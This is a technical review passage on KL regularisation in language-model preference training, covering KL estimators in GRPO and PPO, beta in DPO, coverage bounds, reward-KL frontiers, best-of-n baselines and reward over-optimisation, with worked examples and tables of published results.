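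In the same experiments, smaller values of $\beta$ did better throughout, and on a code-reasoning task the run without a penalty did best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where responses come from a policy several updates old. Runs without a penalty were unstable there, but a $\beta$ of only 0.005 kept training stable as long as the trainer used $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

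*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models that refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. With $k_1$ in the loss, the estimated divergence became strongly negative, even though a true KL divergence can't be negative, and the gradients grew out of control. Training was smooth when $k_2$ was used instead.

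The advice to put $k_1$ in the reward does not carry over to GRPO. Yao and colleagues tried it on three Qwen3 models, and all three runs collapsed. They attribute this to GRPO's normalisation, which distorts the objective when the penalty is subtracted first. Suppose a group has two responses, both correct, with total log ratios of 3 and 5, and $\beta$ is 0.001. Their penalised rewards are 0.997 and 0.995, which normalisation turns into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer. A smaller $\beta$ would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

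### Old samples and later tokens

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps $k_3$ in the loss but multiplies it by PPO's probability ratio. This was meant to correct for samples from the old policy, and it also repairs the gradient. Differentiating the product adds $k_3$ itself to the coefficient of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and

$$\Big(1-\tfrac1u\Big) + \Big(\tfrac1u - 1 + \log u\Big) = \log u$$

which is the correct coefficient. The difference is greatest for tokens that the policy has almost abandoned. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, the uncorrected coefficient is −99 and the correct one is −4.6. The DeepSeek team reports that such large weights made training noisy and unstable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights the other variants need when the samples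 are old, and *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives its own corrected losses.

These corrections apply to one token at a time, but each token also affects the ones after it. Suppose the first token is either X or Y, and the policy assigns each the same probability as the reference model does. After X the two models' probabilities remain the same, but after Y the policy's log ratios add up to 2. A penalty in the loss gives the first token no gradient, whereas a penalty in PPO's reward subtracts an extra $2\beta$ from the return for Y, because PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it. The gradient of the loss penalty is therefore only part of the gradient of the full divergence, as both Tang and Munos and Yao and colleagues point out.

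Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, restores the missing part. It computes GRPO's advantages from the original rewards, then subtracts from each token's advantage $\beta$ times the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. The table gives the percentage of problems from two mathematics competitions that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | 4B, AIME 2024 | 4B, AIME 2025 | 30B, AIME 2024 | 30B, AIME 2025 |
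|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without KL | 29.4 | 34.2 | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with KL in the loss | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 22.0 |
| FRPO | 41.1 | 42.2 | 63.9 | 45.2 |

The more accurate gradient scored clearly best on the larger model, but the ordinary KL loss scored best on the smaller one. Some of these differences could be luck, because the published error ranges come from resampling the answers, not from repeated training runs. The derivation supports the future term more strongly than these scores do.

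### What β controls in DPO

DPO avoids these estimation problems because it never estimates a KL divergence. Its $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the log ratios of two recorded responses. If 73.1% of labels favour one response, the loss is lowest when the log odds between the two have moved by $1/\beta$ from their reference value. That shift is 1 nat at $\beta = 1$ and 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. $\beta$ therefore restrains only how the policy divides probability between responses that someone has compared.

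PPO can control the total divergence by adjusting $\beta$ during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence, then raised $\beta$ when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. DPO does not measure the divergence during training, so adjusting $\beta$ this way would require generating responses just for that purpose.

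Things can go wrong when there is a third response. Suppose C is a useless answer with a reward of 0, the same as B's, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.18, B 0.72 and C 0.10, so A and B are still in the ratio of one to four. The data compare only A and B, 73.1% of the labels favour A, and $\beta = 1$. Each row of the table is a policy that minimises the DPO loss.

| A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference model | KL-regularised goal |
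|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.364 | 0.536 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.202 | 0.298 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.77 | −1.73 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, which is 0.68 in every row. In the last row, both recorded responses are far less likely than they were at the start, but the loss is still at its minimum. PPO would move away from this policy, because nine out of ten sampled responses would be C, each with a penalty of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, and C's advantage would be negative.

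The table shows outcomes that the loss permits, but training won't necessarily reach them. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount, and leave C's unchanged. C's probability would then rise only from 0.10 to 0.12. Larger shifts require shared weights, so that lowering one response also lowers similar ones. Language models have shared weights, so what matters is how far they move probability in practice and whether the responses that gain it are bad.

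### Coverage and unrecorded responses

Xu and colleagues gave an early version of this example. Their reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two compared responses and 0 to a third. DPO can minimise its loss while assigning probability 0.9 to the third response, which PPO can't produce. They conclude that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those DPO can find. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about such responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting them.

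This example depends on unanimous labels and on a reference probability of exactly zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes the first condition, assuming instead that DPO's implicit rewards are accurate, on average, for responses that the reference model produces. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the implicit reward of every covered response is too low by 0.1. The covered responses have a total probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, so the other 9.5% must go to responses the reference model never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

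A language model gives every sequence a nonzero probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite. If the reference model gave the unrecorded response a probability of $e^{-100}$, that 9.5% would add about 9 nats to the divergence.

If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. This is because the optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference model on the KL-regularised objective, and its expected reward can be at most $2R'$ higher. DPO lacks this guarantee. In the three-response example, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is 1 nat at $\beta = 1$, which rules out the last row of the table.

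Song and colleagues turn this into two theorems about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest probability ratio to the reference model that any policy could reach, while RLHF's depends on the largest ratio among policies within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference model. Song and colleagues conjecture that the weaker condition Raheja and Pochhi report, covering only the optimal policy, would not be enough.

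Because these ratios can be very large, the theorems provide only limited guarantees for real models. If some response has a reference probability of $10^{-50}$, DPO's bound is multiplied by $10^{50}$ and becomes too loose to be useful. RLHF's factor is finite, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

The separation also depends on the reward model being bounded. An unbounded reward model could score a response absent from the data so highly that RLHF would favour it too. The result is therefore consistent with Swamy and colleagues' proof of shared optima, which assumes no such difference between the two methods' rewards. In practice, trainers clip or normalise rewards, but DPO's implicit rewards have no comparable limit.

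Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the measurement DPO lacks, of divergence on the policy's own responses. The policy generates unlabelled responses during training, and the trainer penalises their log ratios, as it does when $k_1$ is in the reward. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 nats with DPO to 49 with HyPO, and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27. Because HyPO keeps DPO's loss and data, this is fairly direct evidence that DPO's own $\beta$ leaves much of the divergence uncontrolled.

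*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses declined steadily during DPO training. The paper infers that irrelevant responses gain probability, and attributes this to the form of the loss as well as the fixed data. But any two long responses have a negligible share of the total probability to begin with, so their decline doesn't show whether better or worse responses gained the probability they lost.

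Song and colleagues give a case where the replacement is an improvement. Three responses start with equal probability, and the model describes them by features that place the second halfway between the first and the third. Suppose 73.1% of labels prefer the second to the first and $\beta = 1$. The model extends this preference to the third response, and the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both recorded responses become less likely, and the third, which nobody compared, becomes more likely. This is desirable if quality does increase from the first response to the third.

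DPO cannot ensure that good responses gain probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss has no explicit gradient to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the comparisons. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which a restricted set of policies makes DPO extrapolate wrongly, so that the preferred response loses probability while a bad one gains it. The paper's alternative method, which adds a chi-squared penalty, raises the preferred response's probability in the same case.

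### The best β for DPO

The same paper argues that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, but that this makes it learn less from the preferences. In experiments on ordinary data, small values have worked better. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two seven-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

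| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text |

The best values of $\beta$ were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both models. A small $\beta$ helps the policy reverse the reference model's mistakes. Mistral gave the better response the higher probability in 60.5% of validation pairs at 0.01, compared with 49.5% at 0.1. But a small $\beta$ also produced extreme changes in the probabilities of some tokens, which Liu, Liu and Cohan suspect caused the degeneration.

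The sweep doesn't refute the theory, because each checkpoint was chosen by its validation loss, and early stopping is itself a form of regularisation. But the sweep shows that the useful range can be narrow. Tulu's best value was 0.02, and at 0.01 it did worse than without DPO.

These numbers aren't comparable with the $\beta$ of a PPO or GRPO run. In DPO, the labels fix the scale of the rewards through the Bradley-Terry model. In PPO, the scale depends on the reward model, and doubling all its scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. GRPO normalises the rewards, which removes their original scale, and a KL penalty in its loss acts on individual tokens.

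### Training without a KL term

Open training recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps it, with the corrected estimator, but the team found that the strength needed varies by domain and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. DAPO, an open-source recipe from 2025, drops it. According to Shah and colleagues, the reasons for dropping it are freer exploration and lower memory use, since the trainer no longer has to load a reference model. They add that Prime-RL, the library they used for their asynchronous runs, seems to have removed its KL loss too.

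According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, ProRL, another 2025 recipe, uses $k_2$ in the loss and periodically resets the reference model, which recovered the performance lost with a fixed reference while keeping long runs stable. The RLHF Book lecture summarises current practice as a small fixed $\beta$ or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term. Its example of a small fixed $\beta$ is open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, which uses 0.05 in the loss.

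Dropping the KL penalty breaks the derivation that connects PPO to DPO, since the formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by $\beta$. DPO also needs the penalty. At $\beta = 0$, its loss is $\log 2$ for every policy, so its gradient is zero.

Even with a very small $\beta$, the KL penalty determines how the optimal policy divides probability among correct solutions. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with 0.6. As $\beta$ shrinks, the KL-regularised optimum approaches 0.75 and 0.25 for the correct solutions, which preserves their original ratio. Without the penalty, every division between them is equally good, including one that gives one of them zero probability, and the reference model serves only as the starting point for training.

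The other proposed connections hold without the KL penalty. GRPO's first step on one right and one wrong response has the same direction as DPO's. Removing the penalty strengthens the connection through human-aware losses, because only the KL term kept GRPO's complete loss out of that family. A reasoning model trained without a KL term therefore has a loss in the same family as DPO's, but it isn't trained on the objective from which DPO was derived.

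## How much reward each method gains for its divergence

Because $\beta$ has different effects in PPO and DPO, researchers compare the methods by plotting each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. If PPO and DPO optimise the same objective and both reach its optimum, their curves should coincide. In experiments the curves usually differ, and which one is higher varies between studies.

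To draw such a curve, a researcher trains several policies with different values of $\beta$ or, in PPO, different target divergences, and has each one answer prompts held out from training. The reward is the average score of the responses. The divergence is the log ratio summed over the tokens of each response, then averaged across responses. Many studies also plot checkpoints saved during each run.

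### The best reward at each divergence

The reward-KL frontier is the curve of the highest reward a policy can earn at each divergence. Policies that maximise the KL-regularised objective lie on this frontier, because a policy with the same divergence and more reward would score higher. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that varying $\beta$ traces out the whole frontier, which limits every training method, whatever its loss.

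In the two-response example, the average reward is simply A's probability, which starts at 0.2.

| $\beta$ | Average reward | Gain over the reference model | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.474 |
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.732 | 1.266 |
| close to 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.609 |

The first 0.109 nats of divergence increase the reward by 0.205, while the last 0.34 nats increase it by only 0.07. The slope of the frontier at each point is $\beta$, so near $\beta = 0.5$ another 0.01 nats increases the reward by about 0.005.

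Any policy that favours A more than the reference model does lies on this frontier, since A's probability fixes both the reward and the divergence. A policy can fall below the frontier only if there are more responses or more prompts. In the earlier example with a useless third response, C, one policy that minimised the DPO loss gave A a probability of 0.202 at a divergence of 0.57 nats, most of which came from making C more likely. The best policy at that divergence gives A a probability of about 0.66.

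With several prompts, a policy can also get less reward because it divides its divergence poorly among them. Suppose there are two prompts, each like the two-response example. If the policy stays at the reference model on one and gives A a probability of 0.932 on the other, its average reward is 0.57 and its average divergence is 0.63 nats. If it moved equally far from the reference model on both prompts, its average reward would be 0.72 at the same average divergence.

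### Estimating the limit from the reference model's responses

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gain in reward along the frontier. Their starting point is the expression that DPO also uses, in which the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Averaging it over the optimal policy's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtracting gives

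$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

In the two-response example at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.1092 and 0.0954, which add up to the gain of 0.2046. Earlier work either described the gain as roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence or proved that it grows no faster than that for certain reward distributions. The new formula holds for any distribution of rewards.

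The formula needs the optimal policy, which nobody has before training. But the optimal policy is just the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, so responses from the reference model are enough to estimate the frontier. For each prompt, one samples $n$ responses, scores them, and gives response $i$ a weight $w_i$ proportional to $\exp(r_i/\beta)$, with the weights adding up to 1. The estimates are then equivalent to

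$$\text{gain} \approx \sum_i w_i r_i - \frac1n\sum_i r_i, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \sum_i w_i\log(n\,w_i)$$

If ten samples contain A twice and B eight times, the two A's have a combined weight of 0.405 at $\beta = 1$, and the formulas give exactly the frontier point in the table. This requires no training, and the same samples work for every $\beta$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were enough for most of the curve. They used 10,000 because a few high-scoring responses dominate the average at small values of $\beta$.

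However, the estimated divergence can't exceed $\log n$, or about 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. Responses too rare to appear in the sample can't count towards the limit, no matter how good they are.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It changes no weights, but it still defines a policy, with its own divergence from the reference model. If no two responses have the same score, that divergence is

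$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This divergence is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 3.86 for $n = 128$ and 8.21 for $n = 10{,}000$. It grows slowly, while the compute needed grows in proportion to $n$. The formula overstates the divergence when scores tie. In the two-response example, best-of-4 chooses A with probability 0.59, and its divergence from the reference model is only 0.36 nats.

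Best-of-n selects responses by rank, regardless of how much their rewards differ, whereas the optimal policy weights them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The two methods can still achieve similar rewards. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, best-of-4 raises the average to 0.800, and the optimal policy at the same divergence raises it to 0.804. Earlier work proved that best-of-n can't reach the frontier exactly for any finite $n$, but in this example its gain is only about 1% smaller.

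### How far the trained policies fall below the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, GRPO, PPO and DPO with the estimated frontier on two tasks. In the safety task, Zephyr-7B had to respond safely to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. In the summarisation task, Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts. A reward model trained on human comparisons scored the responses for each task. The table shows the largest gain each method achieved within the range of the estimated frontier, which extended to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarisation.

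| Method | Safety gain | Share of limit | Summarisation gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

At every divergence, best-of-n was on or near the frontier and the three trained methods were well below it. PPO was clearly ahead of DPO on safety, but the two were almost level on summarisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best PPO summarisation runs out of their main plot because they were so noisy. The best of the remaining PPO runs gained 0.187 in reward, less than DPO.

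At the high-divergence end of the safety curve, best-of-n agrees with the estimated limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. The estimated divergence there is 9.14 nats, close to the maximum of 9.2 for 10,000 samples, so nearly all the weight must be on the best sample for each prompt. The estimated limit is therefore roughly the reward of best-of-10,000. The true limit is probably higher, which would put the trained policies even further below it. At smaller divergences the estimate doesn't depend on a single sample, so the agreement there is evidence that best-of-n is nearly optimal.

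Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the gap points to "a structural limitation of these RL methods", which goes further than their evidence. Best-of-n uses the reward model to choose a response each time it answers a prompt, while a trained policy must answer new prompts using only what it learned in training. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of learning rather than from the loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also suggest that the trained methods see too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards need recalibrating. Best-of-n is not a practical replacement, since it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt to come close to the limit at high divergence.

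DPO is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because the other three methods use the reward model's scores directly, whereas DPO trains only on the preference data used to train such models. A DPO policy could match people's preferences well and still lack features that this particular reward model scores highly.

A check with five random seeds compared only PPO and GRPO, using the area under each method's reward-KL curve. PPO had the larger area on both tasks, although GRPO had the larger maximum gain. The summarisation areas can't cover the same range as the table, though. A gain of 0.214 sustained over all 7.96 nats would give an area of only 1.7, but four of the five PPO seeds have areas between 2.2 and 2.4. Results varied little between seeds, especially on safety, but the check can't establish which method is better.

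### Why earlier comparisons disagree

In the first comparison, in 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and provided the true reward for evaluation. Across 22 runs of several methods, they varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target divergence from 3 to 12 nats for PPO, and measured each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence. It also beat PPO when PPO trained directly on the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap, and PPO must have optimised the reward inefficiently.

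Tuning could account for much of that inefficiency. In the safety experiment by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the best gain of each PPO run ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across 13 settings, and six of the 13 runs did worse than the best DPO run. DPO's gains also varied widely, from 0.51 to 1.69 across 18 settings, while GRPO's varied far less, from 1.89 to 2.12. A researcher who tried only a few PPO settings could easily have concluded that DPO did better than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues did tune one of their two versions of PPO with the true reward, but the test used four target divergences and one small model.

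How much reward a method gains for its divergence also depends on the difficulty of the task. If half of the reference model's responses already have the desired property, a policy needs only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of divergence to produce it every time. If one response in a thousand has it, the policy needs 6.9 nats. On an easy task the reward soon levels off, so a method that keeps moving away from the reference model looks inefficient even if it reached that level quickly. On a hard task, methods may differ mainly in whether they find good responses at all. A ranking of methods on film reviews may therefore not hold for mathematics or safety.

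Another 2023 comparison, by Wu and colleagues, came out differently. It tested their pairwise method, P3O, against PPO and an online version of DPO. This version of DPO generated fresh pairs and labelled them with a reward model, so it learned from the same scores as the other methods. On Reddit summaries, DPO needed 25% more divergence than P3O to reach the same reward. The following figures, from a dialogue task, are for each method's highest-reward checkpoint, with gains measured from the supervised fine-tuned model.

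| Method | Reward gain | KL per response | KL per token | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.582 | 7.02 | 0.06 | 109 |
| P3O | 0.893 | 9.83 | 0.12 | 80 |
| Online DPO | 0.897 | 12.01 | 0.14 | 89 |

P3O clearly beats online DPO here, since it gained almost the same reward with less divergence. The comparison between PPO and DPO is less clear because both the reward and the divergence differ. PPO gained slightly more reward per nat of divergence, 0.083 against 0.075. But each additional nat normally adds less reward, so this ratio favours whichever policy diverged less. If reward grows with the square root of the divergence, DPO is ahead, with 0.26 per square-root nat against PPO's 0.22. Settling this would require comparing the two policies at the same divergence.

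The comparison also depends on whether divergence is measured per response or per token. DPO's divergence was 1.7 times PPO's per response but more than twice PPO's per token, because PPO wrote longer responses. The KL-regularised goal uses the sum over the whole response, so that sum is the right measure for testing whether a method reaches the goal. A per-token average can make a policy look closer to the reference model just because it writes longer responses.

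The tuning here favoured PPO, the reverse of what may have happened in the sentiment test. Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave PPO the best reward-KL curve, then used the same rate for P3O and DPO. They also tested P3O without its clip. The clip improved the reward for a given divergence, especially early in training and at high learning rates, but slightly lowered the final reward. This suggests that clipping can help a method gain more reward for the same divergence, even though it doesn't limit total drift.

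A more recent experiment found almost no difference between two very different losses. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, trained a policy by having it predict the value of each token. Their method, KLQ, writes this value as

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the predicted value of the text so far. The first term is DPO's implicit reward for a single token. Unlike DPO, KLQ samples from the current policy and fits these values to scores from a reward model, using a squared error.

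Brown and colleagues varied the KL coefficient for KLQ and PPO on Reddit summaries and dialogue, using one-billion-parameter Pythia models. On held-out prompts, the two methods' reward-KL curves were very similar. The curves were noisy enough that reward sometimes fell as divergence rose, so small differences may have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that a method that uses log ratios to the reference model, as DPO does, can have a similar trade-off between reward and divergence to PPO's.

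### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

A method can do well on a reward-KL plot and still produce worse responses, because the plotted reward usually only approximates response quality. The score a method trains on is called the proxy reward, and the quality it approximates is the true reward. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

This can happen even with perfect optimisation. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.20, response B 0.79 and a strange response C 0.01. Only A is good, with a true reward of 1, but the proxy reward is 1 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C. The table shows the optimal policies for the proxy.

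| $\beta$ | KL divergence in nats | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Every row is on the frontier for the proxy reward. C is so rare at first that its inflated score has little effect, but a small $\beta$ magnifies the error exponentially. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general formula for the lost reward that also contains the exponential of the proxy's error divided by $\beta$.

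Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements at that scale would have been expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas described the true reward well:

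$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas the true reward rises to a peak, at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for PPO, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

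Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using a larger policy didn't make over-optimisation worse, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimise. This agrees with the gap that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found four years later, although Gao and colleagues ran PPO mostly with default settings and usually without a KL penalty. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy reward instead of the same divergence, and PPO's true reward reached a higher peak despite the extra divergence.

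At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the true reward. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the hyperparameters. Even so, it shows that a method can earn more proxy reward at the same divergence without producing better responses, so a plot of proxy reward may exaggerate the differences in quality between methods.

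Training without a separate reward model does not protect DPO from over-optimisation. If labels in the example with C followed the Bradley-Terry model with the proxy's rewards, DPO's optimal policies would be exactly those in the table. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight decline late in their dialogue training was due to over-optimisation. In a 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO and similar methods deteriorate across a wide range of divergences, often before completing one pass over the data.

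Averaging several reward models can reduce the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and reward models built from the same language model are likely to share some.

They also criticise the Bradley-Terry model for recording only which response is better, although the split of the labels also indicates how much better it is. Their example is more convincing, and it is a form of the coverage problem that DPO shares. If labellers compare direct answers only with each other and step-by-step answers only with each other, adding 10 to the reward of every step-by-step answer leaves the reward model's loss unchanged but greatly changes the best policy.

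### Whether KL divergence measures harmful drift

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method during training but should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Some changes to a policy greatly increase divergence without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

Suppose a policy begins every response with a polite phrase that the reference model uses 1% of the time, then continues exactly as the reference model would after that phrase. Its divergence from the reference model is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. Another policy gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the reference model, and otherwise matches it. Its divergence is only 0.15 nats, about a thirtieth of the polite policy's.

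The divergence also doesn't show which abilities a policy has lost. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that set a loudspeaker's sound. They tested DPO and GRPO with $\beta$ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At low values, DPO policies lost the ability to write the two numbers in the required format. GRPO kept the format in every answer even at $\beta = 0$. (Only the positive values are a real test of ordinary DPO, which can't learn at zero.)

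The difference arose because GRPO gave a reward of −1 to any malformed answer it generated, whereas DPO could learn only from the recorded pairs and so could not correct new kinds of mistake. But with GRPO at $\beta = 0.5$, the smaller model used the correct format only 81% of the time when training sampled two responses per prompt, compared with 100% when it sampled eight. Rewarding the behaviour one wants to preserve can therefore do more than a KL penalty, provided that training samples enough responses.

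Policies with similar rewards and divergences can also differ in quality. Brown and colleagues found almost identical curves for KLQ and PPO, but KLQ's responses won more of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini at every KL coefficient on both tasks. Each test used only 32 prompts, so the size of KLQ's advantage is uncertain. In the dialogue experiment by Wu and colleagues, the policy with higher divergence did produce worse responses. Online DPO, which diverged more than P3O, won 49.5% of their comparisons when scored by the reward model, but only 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. Divergence can be a useful sign that a policy has begun to exploit its reward model, even if it can't show what the harm is.

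Measured reward can also mislead when people disagree. Suppose 70% of users value response A at 0.2 and response B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, 0.30 compared with 0.14. But if each user follows a Bradley-Terry model in which differences in value are multiplied by 10, A wins about 62% of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these labels would therefore score A higher, and a policy on its reward-divergence frontier would move towards the response that is worse on average.

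Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best average value possible under a KL limit by the average value a method delivers under the same limit. In the worst case, this ratio can grow exponentially with the multiplier, which is 10 in the example. The problem affects RLHF and DPO equally, because they have the same optimal policy in this analysis. An alternative method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons keeps the ratio to about half the multiplier.

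## Whether the loss or the source of data explains the results

PPO usually trains online, on responses newly sampled from the policy, while DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed dataset. When a standard PPO run beats a standard DPO run, the loss and the data both differ, so the result can't show which was responsible.

The Humanline experiments varied both the loss and the source of data, and moving from offline to online data made more difference than switching between DPO's loss and GRPO's. Most other studies also find that the source of data matters more, but nearly all of them changed something besides the factor they were testing.

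### The clipped loss on fixed data

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with PPO's clipped loss on a fixed preference dataset, so that PPO and DPO learned from the same responses. They gave each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected response a reward of −1, instead of using a reward model. They trained four Pythia models, with between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets.

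Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, where DPO's loss did significantly better. The ties on models with up to seven billion parameters are weak evidence that the two losses are equally good, because no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone at those sizes. Only the ties on Pythia-12B and Llama-13B are informative.

DPO and offline PPO significantly outperformed SLiC and conditional supervised fine-tuning, which lie outside the human-aware family, only in models with at least 13 billion parameters (at the 5% level, after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons). Only the Llama-13B and Llama-30B models trained with DPO or offline PPO won at least half of their comparisons with the target responses. So the loss can matter when the data are fixed, even though PPO's and DPO's losses gave similar results on most models.

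### How much of PPO the offline version keeps

The old policy in offline PPO was always the reference model, so the gradient would soon have vanished with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a range of 0.25 to 4 worked best.

In the two-response example, suppose A is the preferred response, with an advantage of +1, and B has an advantage of −1. The surrogate goes flat when A's probability reaches 0.36 with the usual clipping range, or 0.80 with the wider one. In standard PPO, the next batch would continue from there. Here the old policy is never updated, so the clipping range helps determine the final policy, much as $\beta$ does in DPO.

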